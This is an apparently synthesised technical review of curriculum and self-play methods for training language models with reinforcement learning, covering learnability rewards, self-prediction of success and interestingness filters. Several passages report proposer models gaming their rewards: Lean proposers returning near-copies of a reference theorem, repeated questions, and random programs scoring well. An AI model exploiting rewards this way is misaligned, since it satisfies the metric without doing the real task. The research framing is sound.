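The Selector uses one of each run's eight processors, so the model's batches are slightly smaller. The table gives percent accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems from OpenMathReasoning. The last column shows how many fewer steps the new method needed to match GRPO's final accuracy.

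| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks RL | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 49% |

The gains of 2.7 to 4.3 points look reliable. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and four random seeds, GRPO averaged 40.3 (standard deviation 0.6) and the new method averaged 44.5 (standard deviation 0.3).

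The advantage shrank on Polaris, a set of about 50,000 questions, where it ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The model can return to each question more often when the set is smaller, so a program can keep a useful history for each one. MoPPS, which keeps such a history, scored 38.9 percent with the largest model, against 35.9 for Goldilocks RL. A predictor is therefore most useful when the set is too large for the model to revisit its questions.

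Without random draws, a selector that always picks the questions it rates highest gets no results for those it has wrongly rated low, so it can't correct its mistakes. However, removing the draws lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. METIS has no random draws and trains its predictions only on problems it has selected. It still covered 88 percent of the mathematics problems in the 4-billion-parameter run, compared with 39 percent for PCL, so its early mistakes were mostly temporary.

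### What a prediction of one half can mean

PCL did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models in the table, although it uses a predictor of the same size and targets medium difficulty. Mahrooghi and colleagues suggest a reason. A predictor trained to minimise squared error on success rates gives the average success rate of all the questions it cannot distinguish. When that average is one half, the model may solve each question half the time, or it may always solve some and never solve the others.

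Let μ be the average success rate of the questions that look alike to the predictor, and let τ² be the variance of their true success rates. Their average learnability is then

average of p(1−p) = μ(1−μ) − τ²

The subtraction matters a great deal when the predictor is uncertain. All three groups of questions below have an average success rate of one half:

| Questions that look alike | Average learnability | Chance that 16 attempts give mixed results |
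|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 0.25 | nearly 100% |
| Half have p = 0.1, half have p = 0.9 | 0.09 | 81% |
| Half have p = 0, half have p = 1 | 0 | 0% |

A program that favors predicted success rates near one half would rank the three groups equally, though GRPO could learn nothing from the last. Predicting the standard deviation of the results avoids this mistake, because uncertainty about which questions are solvable lowers the prediction. If the predicted standard deviation v is accurate on average, at least a fraction 2v of the groups of attempts will have mixed results, so a prediction of 0.4 means at least 80 percent will.

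The training records fit this explanation. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PCL kept the average reward closer to one half, but Goldilocks RL produced substantially fewer groups in which every attempt had the same result. Predicting variability still doesn't solve the coin-toss problem, because a freshly flipped coin would get the highest possible score.

### Are the models any good at judging themselves?

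Outside these training methods, models often predict their own success poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming tasks. Before each task, they asked the model for the probability that it would succeed, and separately had it attempt the task. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate.

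Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they would solve than to tasks they would fail. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. The newest models tested came out in 2025, and later ones may judge themselves more accurately.

Learnability is highest for problems with success rates in the middle of the range, so constant overconfidence can distort a curriculum based on it. If a model overestimates every success rate by 0.2, the problems it places at 0.5 have a true success rate of 0.3, and a program that uses the forecasts will choose problems that are too hard. The same error would not affect a program that only ranked problems from most to least likely to succeed.

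Experiencing failure helped only some of the models. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming tasks in a row, chosen so that the model could solve half of them. The model earned one dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. Accepting or declining every task would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

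Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the offers and made a profit. The profit came from greater caution, since the model didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its average profit stayed near zero. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. At the end, after repeated failures, all of them still predicted success more than half the time.

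METIS also gives the model examples of its recent results, but it has the model predict variance rather than success and corrects the predictions throughout training. A model that predicts poorly at first could therefore still become useful for choosing problems.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the problem?

A model may predict its own results well without self-knowledge, just by knowing which problems are hard, as a teacher may predict a pupil's exam results. To show that a model has special access to its own abilities, a researcher needs to show that it predicts its own results better than a comparable outsider can.

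Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models of about 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. The two were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's results. When they saw the answer too, Qwen was better at judging both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects.

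The comparison on questions alone is weak evidence because Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. Equal accuracy may mean that neither model learned much beyond the average success rate. Xiao and colleagues found similar results with other model families and without fine-tuning, but accuracy alone is inconclusive when one outcome is so much more common.

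They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results of eight different models, with the answers visible. It was 82.0 percent accurate at judging whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, compared with 79.2 percent for the same kind of predictor trained only on that model's own results. Much of what makes an answer likely to be wrong seems to be common to many models, which helps explain why a small outside selector can work.

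The METIS experiments seem to point the other way. Zheng and colleagues compared predictions by the 4-billion-parameter model in training with predictions by a separate copy that started out identical:

| What makes the predictions | Learns from the measured variances | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | Yes | 28.8% |
| The model in training | No | 28.4% |
| A separate copy | Yes | 27.3% |
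| A separate copy | No | 26.9% |

Letting the model in training select the problems led to higher scores than using a separate copy trained in prediction, even though the model itself had no such training. The separate copy brought no benefit over random choice, which scored 27.6 percent.

This could be self-knowledge, or the model in training may have been a better judge of which problems were hard because it had improved at mathematics and the copy had not. Qwen was similarly a better judge of both models' answers. To separate the two explanations, Zheng and colleagues would need an outside judge of equal mathematical ability. Their result also didn't carry over to a different kind of predictor. When they moved PCL's success-rate predictor into the model in training, the score fell from 28.2 to 26.6 percent.

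### Installing self-knowledge by training

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train the ability directly. Their method, ESMA, creates many slightly altered versions of a model by adding random noise to its parameters. Each version answers trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, states whether it knows the answer to each one. The program then moves the model's parameters toward the versions that earned the most reward:

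| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

The reward for a correct answer is never lower than for a wrong answer with the same claim. A simpler reward, based only on whether the claim matches the result, would let a model earn the maximum by answering every problem wrongly and always claiming not to know.

Park and colleagues measured the effect with a score that compares how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. A score of 0 means the claims carry no information, and a score of about 1 means they are moderately informative. A simple match rate between claims and results would be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.68, although its claims matched its results 90.7 percent of the time. The match rate was high mainly because the model answered most questions correctly and almost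 always claimed to know the answer.

Training raised the scores of five open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Based on figures converted from the published rates, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters claimed before training to know 23 percent of the answers it got right and 15 percent of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71 and 31 percent. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also rose from 36 to 51 percent, so training changed more than how well the model judged its own knowledge.

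These claims could still rest on clues in the questions, such as whether a topic sounds familiar. To test this, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, then applied ESMA to ordinary trivia. The model became better at reporting whether it knew the invented facts, although it had never practised judging its knowledge of them. The improvement also carried over to other datasets and languages. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than accurate forecasts alone, but it concerns recalling facts rather than solving multi-step problems.

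A claim to know or not to know is also too coarse for choosing practice problems. Under ESMA's rewards, a model that answers a question correctly with probability p receives 2p on average for claiming to know the answer and 1 for claiming not to, whatever the value of p. The better claim changes at p = 0.5, so the two claims have the same expected reward on the questions a learnability curriculum would choose first.

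## What happens when a model is rewarded for proposing learnable problems?

The methods described so far choose among existing problems, whereas in proposer-solver self-play a language model, the proposer, writes new ones. A solver, which may be the same model or a copy of it, tries to solve them. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, so practice can continue without problems written by people. The approach goes back to game programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against themselves. *LongZero* (2026) lists several versions for language models, including some for games and agents.

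LILO uses the learnability score only to choose which problems the model practises. In self-play, the score becomes a reward, so the model learns to write problems that score well. This doesn't show that the model would look for such problems without being asked to write one.

### Absolute Zero, step by step

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in both roles on Python programs. Every task comes from a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this set and has to supply the rest:

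- In deduction tasks, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction tasks, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that produces it.
- In induction tasks, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

A training step goes as follows:

1. The training system shows the model some of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one of the same type. For deduction and abduction, the model writes a program and an input. For induction, it receives an existing program and writes new inputs and the description.
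2. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a banned package, or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, the output Python computed becomes part of the task.
3. The same model attempts each task several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if all the attempts succeeded or all failed. Badly formatted responses earn −1 in either role.
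5. The system updates the model on both roles together. It normalises the rewards as GRPO does, but across all responses with the same role and task type.

Because of the last step, a task that the solver always solves can still change the model, so the argument about zero-variance groups applies only loosely here.

Self-play started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. They trained six models, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family, and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after self-play for five of the six models. The overall figure is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages, and the results for Qwen2.5 7B after training are its starting scores plus the reported gains.

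| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The Qwen models gained much more in mathematics than in code, although every training task was about code. Among the coding models, the larger ones gained more.

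The paper's main claim is that its 7-billion-parameter coding model, which scored 50.4, beat models trained on problems collected by people. The best of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 questions, but it started from the general Qwen2.5 7B. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero scored only 46.8. Self-play did far better from the coding model, scoring 50.4 against 44.3 for the best competitor with the same starting point.

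The paper also reports that Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the general 7B model, trained without self-play, scored 46.7 overall. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to answer questions properly, as it would in most training after the imitation stage.

### Three rewards, three ideas of "learnable"

Zhao and colleagues call the proposer's reward a learnability reward and describe it as capturing the model's expected improvement. Its formula contains no measurement of improvement, only the solver's success rate. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also reward a proposer for problems near the limit of the solver's ability, but their formula is 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, which is highest at one half. The table compares the two with the learnability score:

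| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward and p(1−p) rank problems in the same order, but Absolute Zero's reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely solves. Under Absolute Zero, a problem solved in one of eight attempts gets seven times the reward of a problem solved in seven of eight, while the other two formulas reward both equally.

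The proposer can't rely on getting exactly one success, however, because a very hard problem often gets none and earns nothing. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the average reward under Absolute Zero's formula is

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the average share of failures. The second is the probability that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer loses a reward of 1. The expected reward is highest at a success rate of about 0.26 with 8 attempts, 0.17 with 16, and 0.04 with 128. Measuring success with more attempts therefore pushes the proposer toward harder problems, whereas the best success rate for the other two rewards stays at one half.

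None of these rewards distinguishes difficulty from luck. Absolute Zero tries to exclude random programs by running each one twice, but a program can give the same output every time and still be impossible for the solver to predict. Suppose a program scrambles its input thoroughly and returns one of eight digits. A solver that can only guess will be right one time in eight. With 8 attempts, the proposer earns 0.53 on average for this program, compared with 0.50 for a problem that the solver really solves half the time.

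### R-Zero: agreement in place of correctness

R-Zero deals with mathematics questions, for which no program can supply the answer. It uses two separate copies of one model, a Challenger that proposes questions and a Solver that answers them. To score a new question, the system collects 10 answers from the Solver and treats the most common one as correct. The "success rate" in R-Zero's reward is the share of the 10 answers that match it.

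Agreement and correctness can differ a lot. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer every time, the question counts as fully solved. A nonsensical question earns the maximum reward if five of the ten answers happen to agree. A question about a freshly flipped coin would earn about 0.75 on average, because ten guesses usually split fairly evenly.

In each round, the Challenger first trains against a frozen Solver. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one 10 times. The Solver trains on the questions for which 3 to 7 of its answers agreed, with the most common answer treated as correct. Huang and colleagues ran three rounds for their main results. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. "Untrained Challenger" means the Solver practised on questions from a Challenger that had received no training for that role.

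| Starting model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 49.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model after the same training, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. Training the Challenger added between 1.5 and 4.9 points. The smallest Qwen model in this table also did nearly as well as when it was trained on human-written problems with known answers, where it averaged 50.6 on the same benchmarks.

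### Where the gains stop

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose to 49.1 by the third round but fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that its self-play baselines, including R-Zero, get worse after two rounds.

One likely cause is that the answers used to reward the Solver became less accurate. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. The Solver's majority answers were right 79 percent of the time in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third, so by then the Solver was being rewarded for a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions.

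A majority vote can teach a model something because the vote is right more often than a single attempt. In the first round, the model that supplied the votes got 48 percent of the questions right in single attempts, 31 points below the vote. In the third round, the gap was 18 points. The vote adds no information from outside the model, so it can only make the model more consistent about what it already tends to answer. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, running a program can produce an output the model would not have predicted.

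Chu and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that start from an outside collection of texts or tasks. They say the starting material limits "the amount of genuinely new learnable information" and may reinforce the model's biases. Their own system has a third model, a judge, which scores the solver's answers and itself trains on pairs of answers in which the better one should be known in advance. For example, it learns to prefer an answer the solver built from smaller subproblems to one it gave in a single attempt. With this judge, the models kept improving for at least ten rounds. The proposer earns 1 minus the judge's average score, even for impossible tasks, so a separate filter has to pick the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most.

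Self-play can also run out of useful problems through repetition. If a question earns a high reward, the proposer can earn it again by writing the same question with small changes. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in each batch by how much their wording overlaps, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in that group. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.1 to 45.8.

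The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can repeat a question in a later batch. It also compares wording, so two questions that need the same reasoning can look different if one is about trains and the other about water tanks. A set of problems may therefore look varied while giving the solver little new practice.

### An independent study of Absolute Zero

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models using Absolute Zero's published code. To see how the problems changed, they collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the original 7-billion-parameter model and its trained version attempt each task 8 times. Tasks from later stages had lower success rates and drew longer answers, so the proposer had learned to write harder problems. The trained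 model adjusted its answer length to a task's difficulty more than the original did.

Outputs became less varied at both model sizes. The study measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always prefers one. Entropy fell throughout training, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. It fell less in the proposer role than in the solver role, and it fell less when only the solver was trained than when both roles were. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the same parameters.

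Replacing Absolute Zero's proposer reward with R-Zero's formula lowered the target difficulty to a success rate of one half. The change had little effect on entropy and reduced final accuracy on the validation problems by 2 percent. This fits Li, Chen and Lu's earlier finding that moderately hard problems, with 2 to 4 successes in 8 attempts, are slightly better for practice than medium ones. With 8 attempts, Absolute Zero's reward peaks in that range. But the difference in accuracy is small and comes from one system, and it doesn't show that the original formula is the best.

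Chae and colleagues also question whether self-play teaches new abilities. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when each had only a few attempts. With many attempts per problem, the original models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that training makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. They also argue formally that self-play cannot give probability to solutions the original model never produces. Since a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, this is better read as a limit on what the trained model will find in a realistic number of attempts.

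None of these experiments isolates the contribution of the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero. *CompassPlay* (2026) comes closer. In its control run, the 7-billion-parameter coding model still wrote and solved problems but earned rewards only for solving them. Over 200 steps, its average coding score rose from 46.6 to 55.0, compared with 56.9 with Absolute Zero's proposer reward. Its mathematics score rose from 40.5 to 48.0, compared with 47.7. The control is a single run, while the other figures average three. Still, most of the gain in coding and all of it in mathematics appeared without a reward for proposing learnable problems.

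### Rewarding measured improvement

All the rewards above use the solver's current results as a stand-in for how much it will learn. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure the learning instead. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a model, a teacher and a student, and a set of hard problems with known answers. It works as follows:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions, each with an answer. It never sees the hard problems.
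2. The student trains briefly on one set, for 10 updates.
3. The system tests the student on 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for the whole set is the student's accuracy after the training minus its accuracy before, averaged over several repeats.
4. The student returns to its earlier state, and the process repeats with the next set.
5. When the teacher's recent average reward exceeds 0.01, the best-trained student becomes the new starting point, so later sets have to improve on it.

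Each of the 64 questions counts for about 1.6 percentage points, so a successful set may help the student solve only one more hard problem. Sundaram and colleagues repeat the student's training to reduce the noise. The reward measures learning progress as a rise in competence, but only the student's competence, and only on problems that the researchers chose.

The SOAR experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and only problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. After training directly on these problems, the model solved 9.6 percent of a separate set of hard MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions to the training raised this by 9.3 points, and the gain on HARP, another set of competition problems, was 4.2 points. Training directly with four times as many attempts per problem added only 2.8 points on MATH, so extra computation alone doesn't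 explain SOAR's gain.

The questions also improved the student's score on OlympiadBench, which was not used in training the teacher. Questions developed on MATH raised it by 6 points, and those developed on HARP raised it by 3. For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues gave the student all 6,750 ordinary training problems from MATH. SOAR's questions, at most 256 of them, produced three quarters as large a gain on the MATH test and half as large a gain on the HARP test.

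They compared this teacher with one rewarded for questions of moderate difficulty, as in earlier self-play. The difficulty-based teacher helped students less and was less reliable. In one of its three training runs, students learned little or nothing from its questions. Its questions also became less varied, as measured by the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For 128 questions, the score was 34.9 for the untrained model, between 32.0 and 34.7 for teachers rewarded for measured gains, and 10.8 for the difficulty-based teacher.

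SOAR's questions were useful even though many had wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the questions, and it found that 63 percent were well-posed and only 33 percent came with a fully correct solution. The difficulty-based teacher's questions had correct solutions 55 percent of the time but helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a model is stuck, a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer. Wrong answers may still explain R-Zero's decline, because its Solver had no real problems with correct answers to train on. SOAR's students did, and this could have undone what they learned from the false answers.

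Rewarding the teacher did not improve its own ability to solve the hard problems. The untrained model could also write useful questions, and in some runs they helped as much as the trained teacher's. Training the teacher mainly made good sets of questions more frequent. All the experiments used a single small model, and the method takes a lot of compute because it trains students repeatedly.

### CompassPlay: gradients in place of practice

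*CompassPlay* replaces the practice sessions with a calculation. Let g(x) be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task x with a verified solution, where the loss measures how improbable the model finds that solution. Let g_ref be the gradient of its loss on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on x then lowers the reference loss by approximately

η × (g(x) · g_ref)

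This inner product also grows when g(x) is merely longer, so the reward divides out the lengths:

reward = cos(g(x), g_ref) = (g(x) · g_ref) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when learning task x should also help with the reference problems. This resembles the gradient comparison in LearnAlign, but it is used to train a model to write problems instead of to select them from a pool. The success rate still acts as a filter, because a task can earn the alignment reward only if the solver succeeds on some but not all attempts.

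The main experiment repeated Absolute Zero's coding self-play and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Averaged over three runs, the new reward gave 58.4 percent on coding and 50.4 on mathematics, against 56.9 and 47.7 for Absolute Zero's reward. The coding gain of 1.5 points is well outside the variation between runs. The mathematics gain of 2.7 points is less certain, because the new method's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the reference problems, the control run without any proposer reward scored highest, at 66.1 percent, against 63.3 for the new reward and 60.7 for Absolute Zero's.

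Computing the gradients also takes time. A full run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for Absolute Zero. With equal computing time, Absolute Zero was ahead in both coding and mathematics after 40 GPU-hours but behind by 1.0 and 0.7 points, respectively, after 69.

The paper also compares the method with its own reconstruction of SOAR, since no public code was available. The reconstruction used 109 GPU-hours for only 20 steps and ended at 42.2 percent on coding and 33.2 percent on mathematics, below the model's starting scores. Each step required 16 training runs for the solver and produced only 2 to 4 different reward values for 256 tasks. This shows that rewarding measured improvement can take a lot of compute and produce coarse rewards, but it is a weak test of SOAR because the reconstruction differed from the original in five ways, ran once, and used coding tasks instead of mathematics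 questions.

A second experiment used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The proposer had to write a new theorem after seeing one that the solver had already proved. The original theorem's proof served as the reference, so repeating that theorem was the surest way to align the gradients. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies. At one checkpoint, 77.5 percent were the original theorem with only the names changed.

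To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 minus the share of words and symbols that the new theorem had in common with the old one. Near-copies fell below 0.5 percent, and the solver needed 40 percent fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as it had by the end of training with the difficulty reward. The final totals were nearly the same, though, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323 theorems, with one run per method. Rewarding novelty alone also eliminated copying, but the solver proved about 8 fewer theorems on average than with the difficulty reward. With alignment and novelty combined, it proved about 14 more.

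## Can a foundation model judge which tasks are interesting?

Most of the signals described so far measure whether a learner can improve at a task, but few measure whether the improvement is worth having. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen could keep getting better at laying out cutlery in slightly new patterns, and a curriculum based on learning progress would keep assigning it those tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the main obstacle to open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring new skills with no fixed end point. The paper adds that earlier formulas for novelty or interest failed when programs optimised them, such as by rewarding many solutions that differed only superficially.

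"OMNI: Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness" proposes using a foundation model, a large model such as GPT-3 trained on very broad data, to judge which tasks are interesting. The paper claims that these models "already internalize human concepts of interestingness" because people often write about what interests and bores them.

### OMNI's filter

The agent in OMNI is a small neural network, separate from the language model. The program chooses its practice tasks as follows:

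1. It gives each task a weight that rises with absolute learning progress, which it computes from the gap between a faster and a slower running average of the agent's success rate.
2. It gives the language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, the candidate tasks and a few worked examples. The model picks the candidates that people would typically find interesting to learn next.
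3. It multiplies the weight of every other candidate by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one new kind of task and 90 minor variations on old ones all show the same progress. If practice were allocated by progress alone, the new task would get about 1 percent of it. After the filter, the 90 variations together have 0.09 times the weight of the new task, so the new task gets 92 percent.

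Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They kept 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood, and labelled them interesting. To these they added 90 boring tasks that ask for between 2 and 10 of something, and 1,023 tasks so hard that the program always counted them as failures. A second environment, BabyAI, is a small grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks, each a chain of up to five instructions such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The agents trained for 100 million steps, ten times with each method, and a task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 percent. The table gives median results:

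| | Random choice | Progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Going by these medians, OMNI's agents learned about 68 of the boring tasks, while the agents that followed progress alone learned 46 despite practising those tasks far more. An agent that reliably finds wood can presumably collect several pieces without special training, so the filter removed unnecessary practice. In BabyAI, the absolute numbers were tiny for every method.

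The OMNI paper tested the language model's judgments by replacing the model with a hand-built oracle. OMNI did almost as well as the version with the oracle, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But the paper defined in advance which tasks were boring, and in Crafter boring meant repetitive. In two further versions of the test, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or the same tasks under other names ("gather wood"), and OMNI again beat learning progress alone. These tests show that GPT-3 could recognise redundancy, but not that it shares people's sense of what is interesting when the tasks are all different.

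### When the model also writes the tasks

A fixed list of tasks limits what an agent can learn, so Zhang and colleagues also ran OMNI without one in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. GPT-4 generated new tasks based on which ones the agent could and could not do, along with code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple. GPT-4's stated rationale was that the next tasks should involve simple interactions, and it suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

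After a million steps, OMNI's agents had learned 13 tasks at a success rate of at least 60 percent. Agents that practised randomly generated tasks learned none, or 2 with a progress curriculum. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 can judge which tasks are interesting, because GPT-4 may have helped mainly by proposing tasks that were easy enough to learn. The random tasks could require up to ten stages in sequence, and one published example involves a butter knife, a soap bottle, a fork and a pot. The researchers could also test each method only on tasks that had come up in training.

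*OMNI-EPIC* (2025) has the foundation model write the environment as a program, so it can invent new worlds as well as new goals, whereas in AI2-THOR the kitchen stayed the same. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), which shares two authors with *OMNI-EPIC*, describes the earlier system as good at finding environments that are individually novel and learnable. According to the paper, *OMNI-EPIC* was not designed to arrange them in a sequence in which each skill prepares the agent for the next.

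### Interesting to whom?

A definition of open-endedness from Google DeepMind makes clear that "interesting" needs an observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or the successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer watches the sequence and learns to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

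- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, some later artifact T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

The second condition, learnability, amounts to learning progress, since it requires the observer's error to fall with experience. Together the conditions rule out two versions of the noisy television. An observer of random static can learn how often each kind of dot appears, but after that nothing is harder to predict than anything else, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and unrelated kind of noise, novelty continues, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones, so the sequence isn't learnable.

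Hughes and colleagues say that the interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer has chosen to learn about, and the observer's error measure reflects that choice. An engineer who tries to predict wing shapes and a painter who tries to predict colour schemes could watch the same sequence of aircraft designs and disagree about whether it is still open-ended. The observer's abilities matter too. In the paper's illustration, a mouse finds every aircraft design surprising but learns nothing from it, an engineering student is surprised and learns, and a superintelligent alien understands the designs but may find nothing new in them. The observer has to choose its error measure before seeing the system, because otherwise it could ignore the artifacts, make up its own, and declare any system open-ended.

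OMNI uses a language model in place of a human observer. The definition has a single observer whose surprise falls as it learns, but OMNI divides that role between the agent, which learns from practice, and the language model, which judges novelty and never changes. A task stops being novel for GPT-3 only because the program adds it to a list of tasks the agent does well. Hughes and colleagues also state that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness, but they cite OMNI for this, so the claim still depends on the experiments above.

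### Forecasting what practice will lead to

A task can be worth practising because it makes other tasks learnable, even if nobody would call it interesting. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that OMNI and similar methods ignore this benefit because they judge each task separately. In their October 2026 paper, which also compared progress with medium difficulty, they ask the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash for two kinds of forecast about the 256 goals in the survival game Craftax.

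The first forecast covers transfer. For every ordered pair of goals, the language model predicts whether getting better at the first would improve the agent at the second or make later practice on the second more productive. Under the instructions, similar wording or a prerequisite in the game's rules is not enough by itself. The second forecast covers readiness. For each goal, the model lists one to three others that the agent should be able to achieve before direct practice is likely to help, or marks the goal as one a beginner could start on. The program repeats all the questions five times with the goals in a different order and averages the answers. Based on the batch sizes in the paper, this takes about 480 queries, all before training starts.

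During training, the program combines the forecasts with measured results. For 80 percent of its choices, it samples goals in proportion to

√|learning progress| × (importance of the goal + downstream value)

where both terms in the bracket are rescaled to a comparable size. The downstream value adds up the importance of the unsolved goals that this one should help with. Each step along a chain of transfer multiplies the contribution by 0.3 and by the share of the five repetitions in which the model predicted the link. If only one goal matters and the model linked another goal to it directly every time, that other goal has a downstream value of 0.3 before rescaling. With one more goal in between, the value would be 0.09.

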